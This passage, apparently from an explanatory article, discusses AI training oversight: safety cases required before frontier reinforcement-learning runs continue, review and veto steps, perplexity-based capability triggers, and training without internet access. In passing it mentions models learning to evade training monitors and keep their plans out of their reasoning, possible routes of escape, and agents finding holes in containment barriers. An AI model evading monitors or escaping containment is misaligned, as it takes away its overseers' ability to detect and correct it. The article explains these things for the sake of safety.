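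A model that loses reward whenever the monitor catches it during training may also learn to evade the monitor, much as traders learn to sell before a halt. Anthropic modified its training monitor to reduce this incentive. OpenAI's guidelines recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automatic graders that set its reward, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Hiding it gives the model less reason to keep its plans out of its reasoning, where a monitor might see them.

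### Safety cases before training continues

These pauses mostly began after something had gone wrong. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents, ideally *safety cases*, before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases.

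A safety case reverses the usual starting point. Under an incident-triggered pause, training goes on until someone finds a reason to stop it, whereas under the proposal it stops unless someone can show why it should go on. The argument has to cover the training itself, the containment of the model and the monitoring. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜淑情, describes the steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
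2. Another team member writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist and a head or vice-president of research, and each can veto the run.
4. During training, an urgent alert that nobody acknowledges in time pauses the run automatically.
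5. If a new problem undermines the case, such as an undiscovered security flaw, a prepared plan pauses all the affected runs.

One objection is that a written case covers only the hazards its writers thought of. A team can show that a model won't escape by any of ten known routes without considering an eleventh. The case then has the same limitation as a learner's model class, and a thorough document may make readers overconfident. The companies' experience supports this objection. OpenAI writes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", and Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of the misbehaviour that came to light in July.

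The dissenting report is a partial answer, because a second person may think of something the first missed. If each person independently has a 20% chance of overlooking a particular hazard, both overlook it only 4% of the time. But colleagues who share the same training and read the same incident reports tend to miss the same hazards, which could keep the figure close to 20%. Agents that attack the defences can widen the search, as they did before OpenAI resumed training in October, but they too look for ways to reach goals that someone has given them.

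The proposal is also limited because it covers reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. OpenAI's long-horizon model showed its unwanted behaviour during internal use, so it could have passed a safety case limited to training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says the company has now introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release.

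OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks that fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. This seems fair, since the first four steps mainly help against hazards that someone can describe, and the fifth at least prepares for the discovery of a hazard that nobody had described.

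OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later suggested that all companies should have to prove their safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They want to base these levels partly on *perplexity*, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of a model's average surprise in bits per fragment of text, so an average surprise of 3 bits gives a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. The restriction would therefore take effect when a model's prediction errors become small, not when they suddenly become large.

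Such a trigger can start a pause without waiting for an incident, and under a shared rule a cautious company wouldn't lose ground to its competitors while it pauses. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure what an agent does when a command fails.

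A hard limit on access offers some protection against hazards that no case mentions. In November, OpenAI said that frontier training should take place without live internet access, given the current state of alignment and monitoring. This rule doesn't require anyone to predict what a model would do online, but it depends on barriers, and OpenAI's agents had found holes in them only weeks earlier. Developers also can't keep the rule once a model is deployed, because many of the tasks people want done need a connection.
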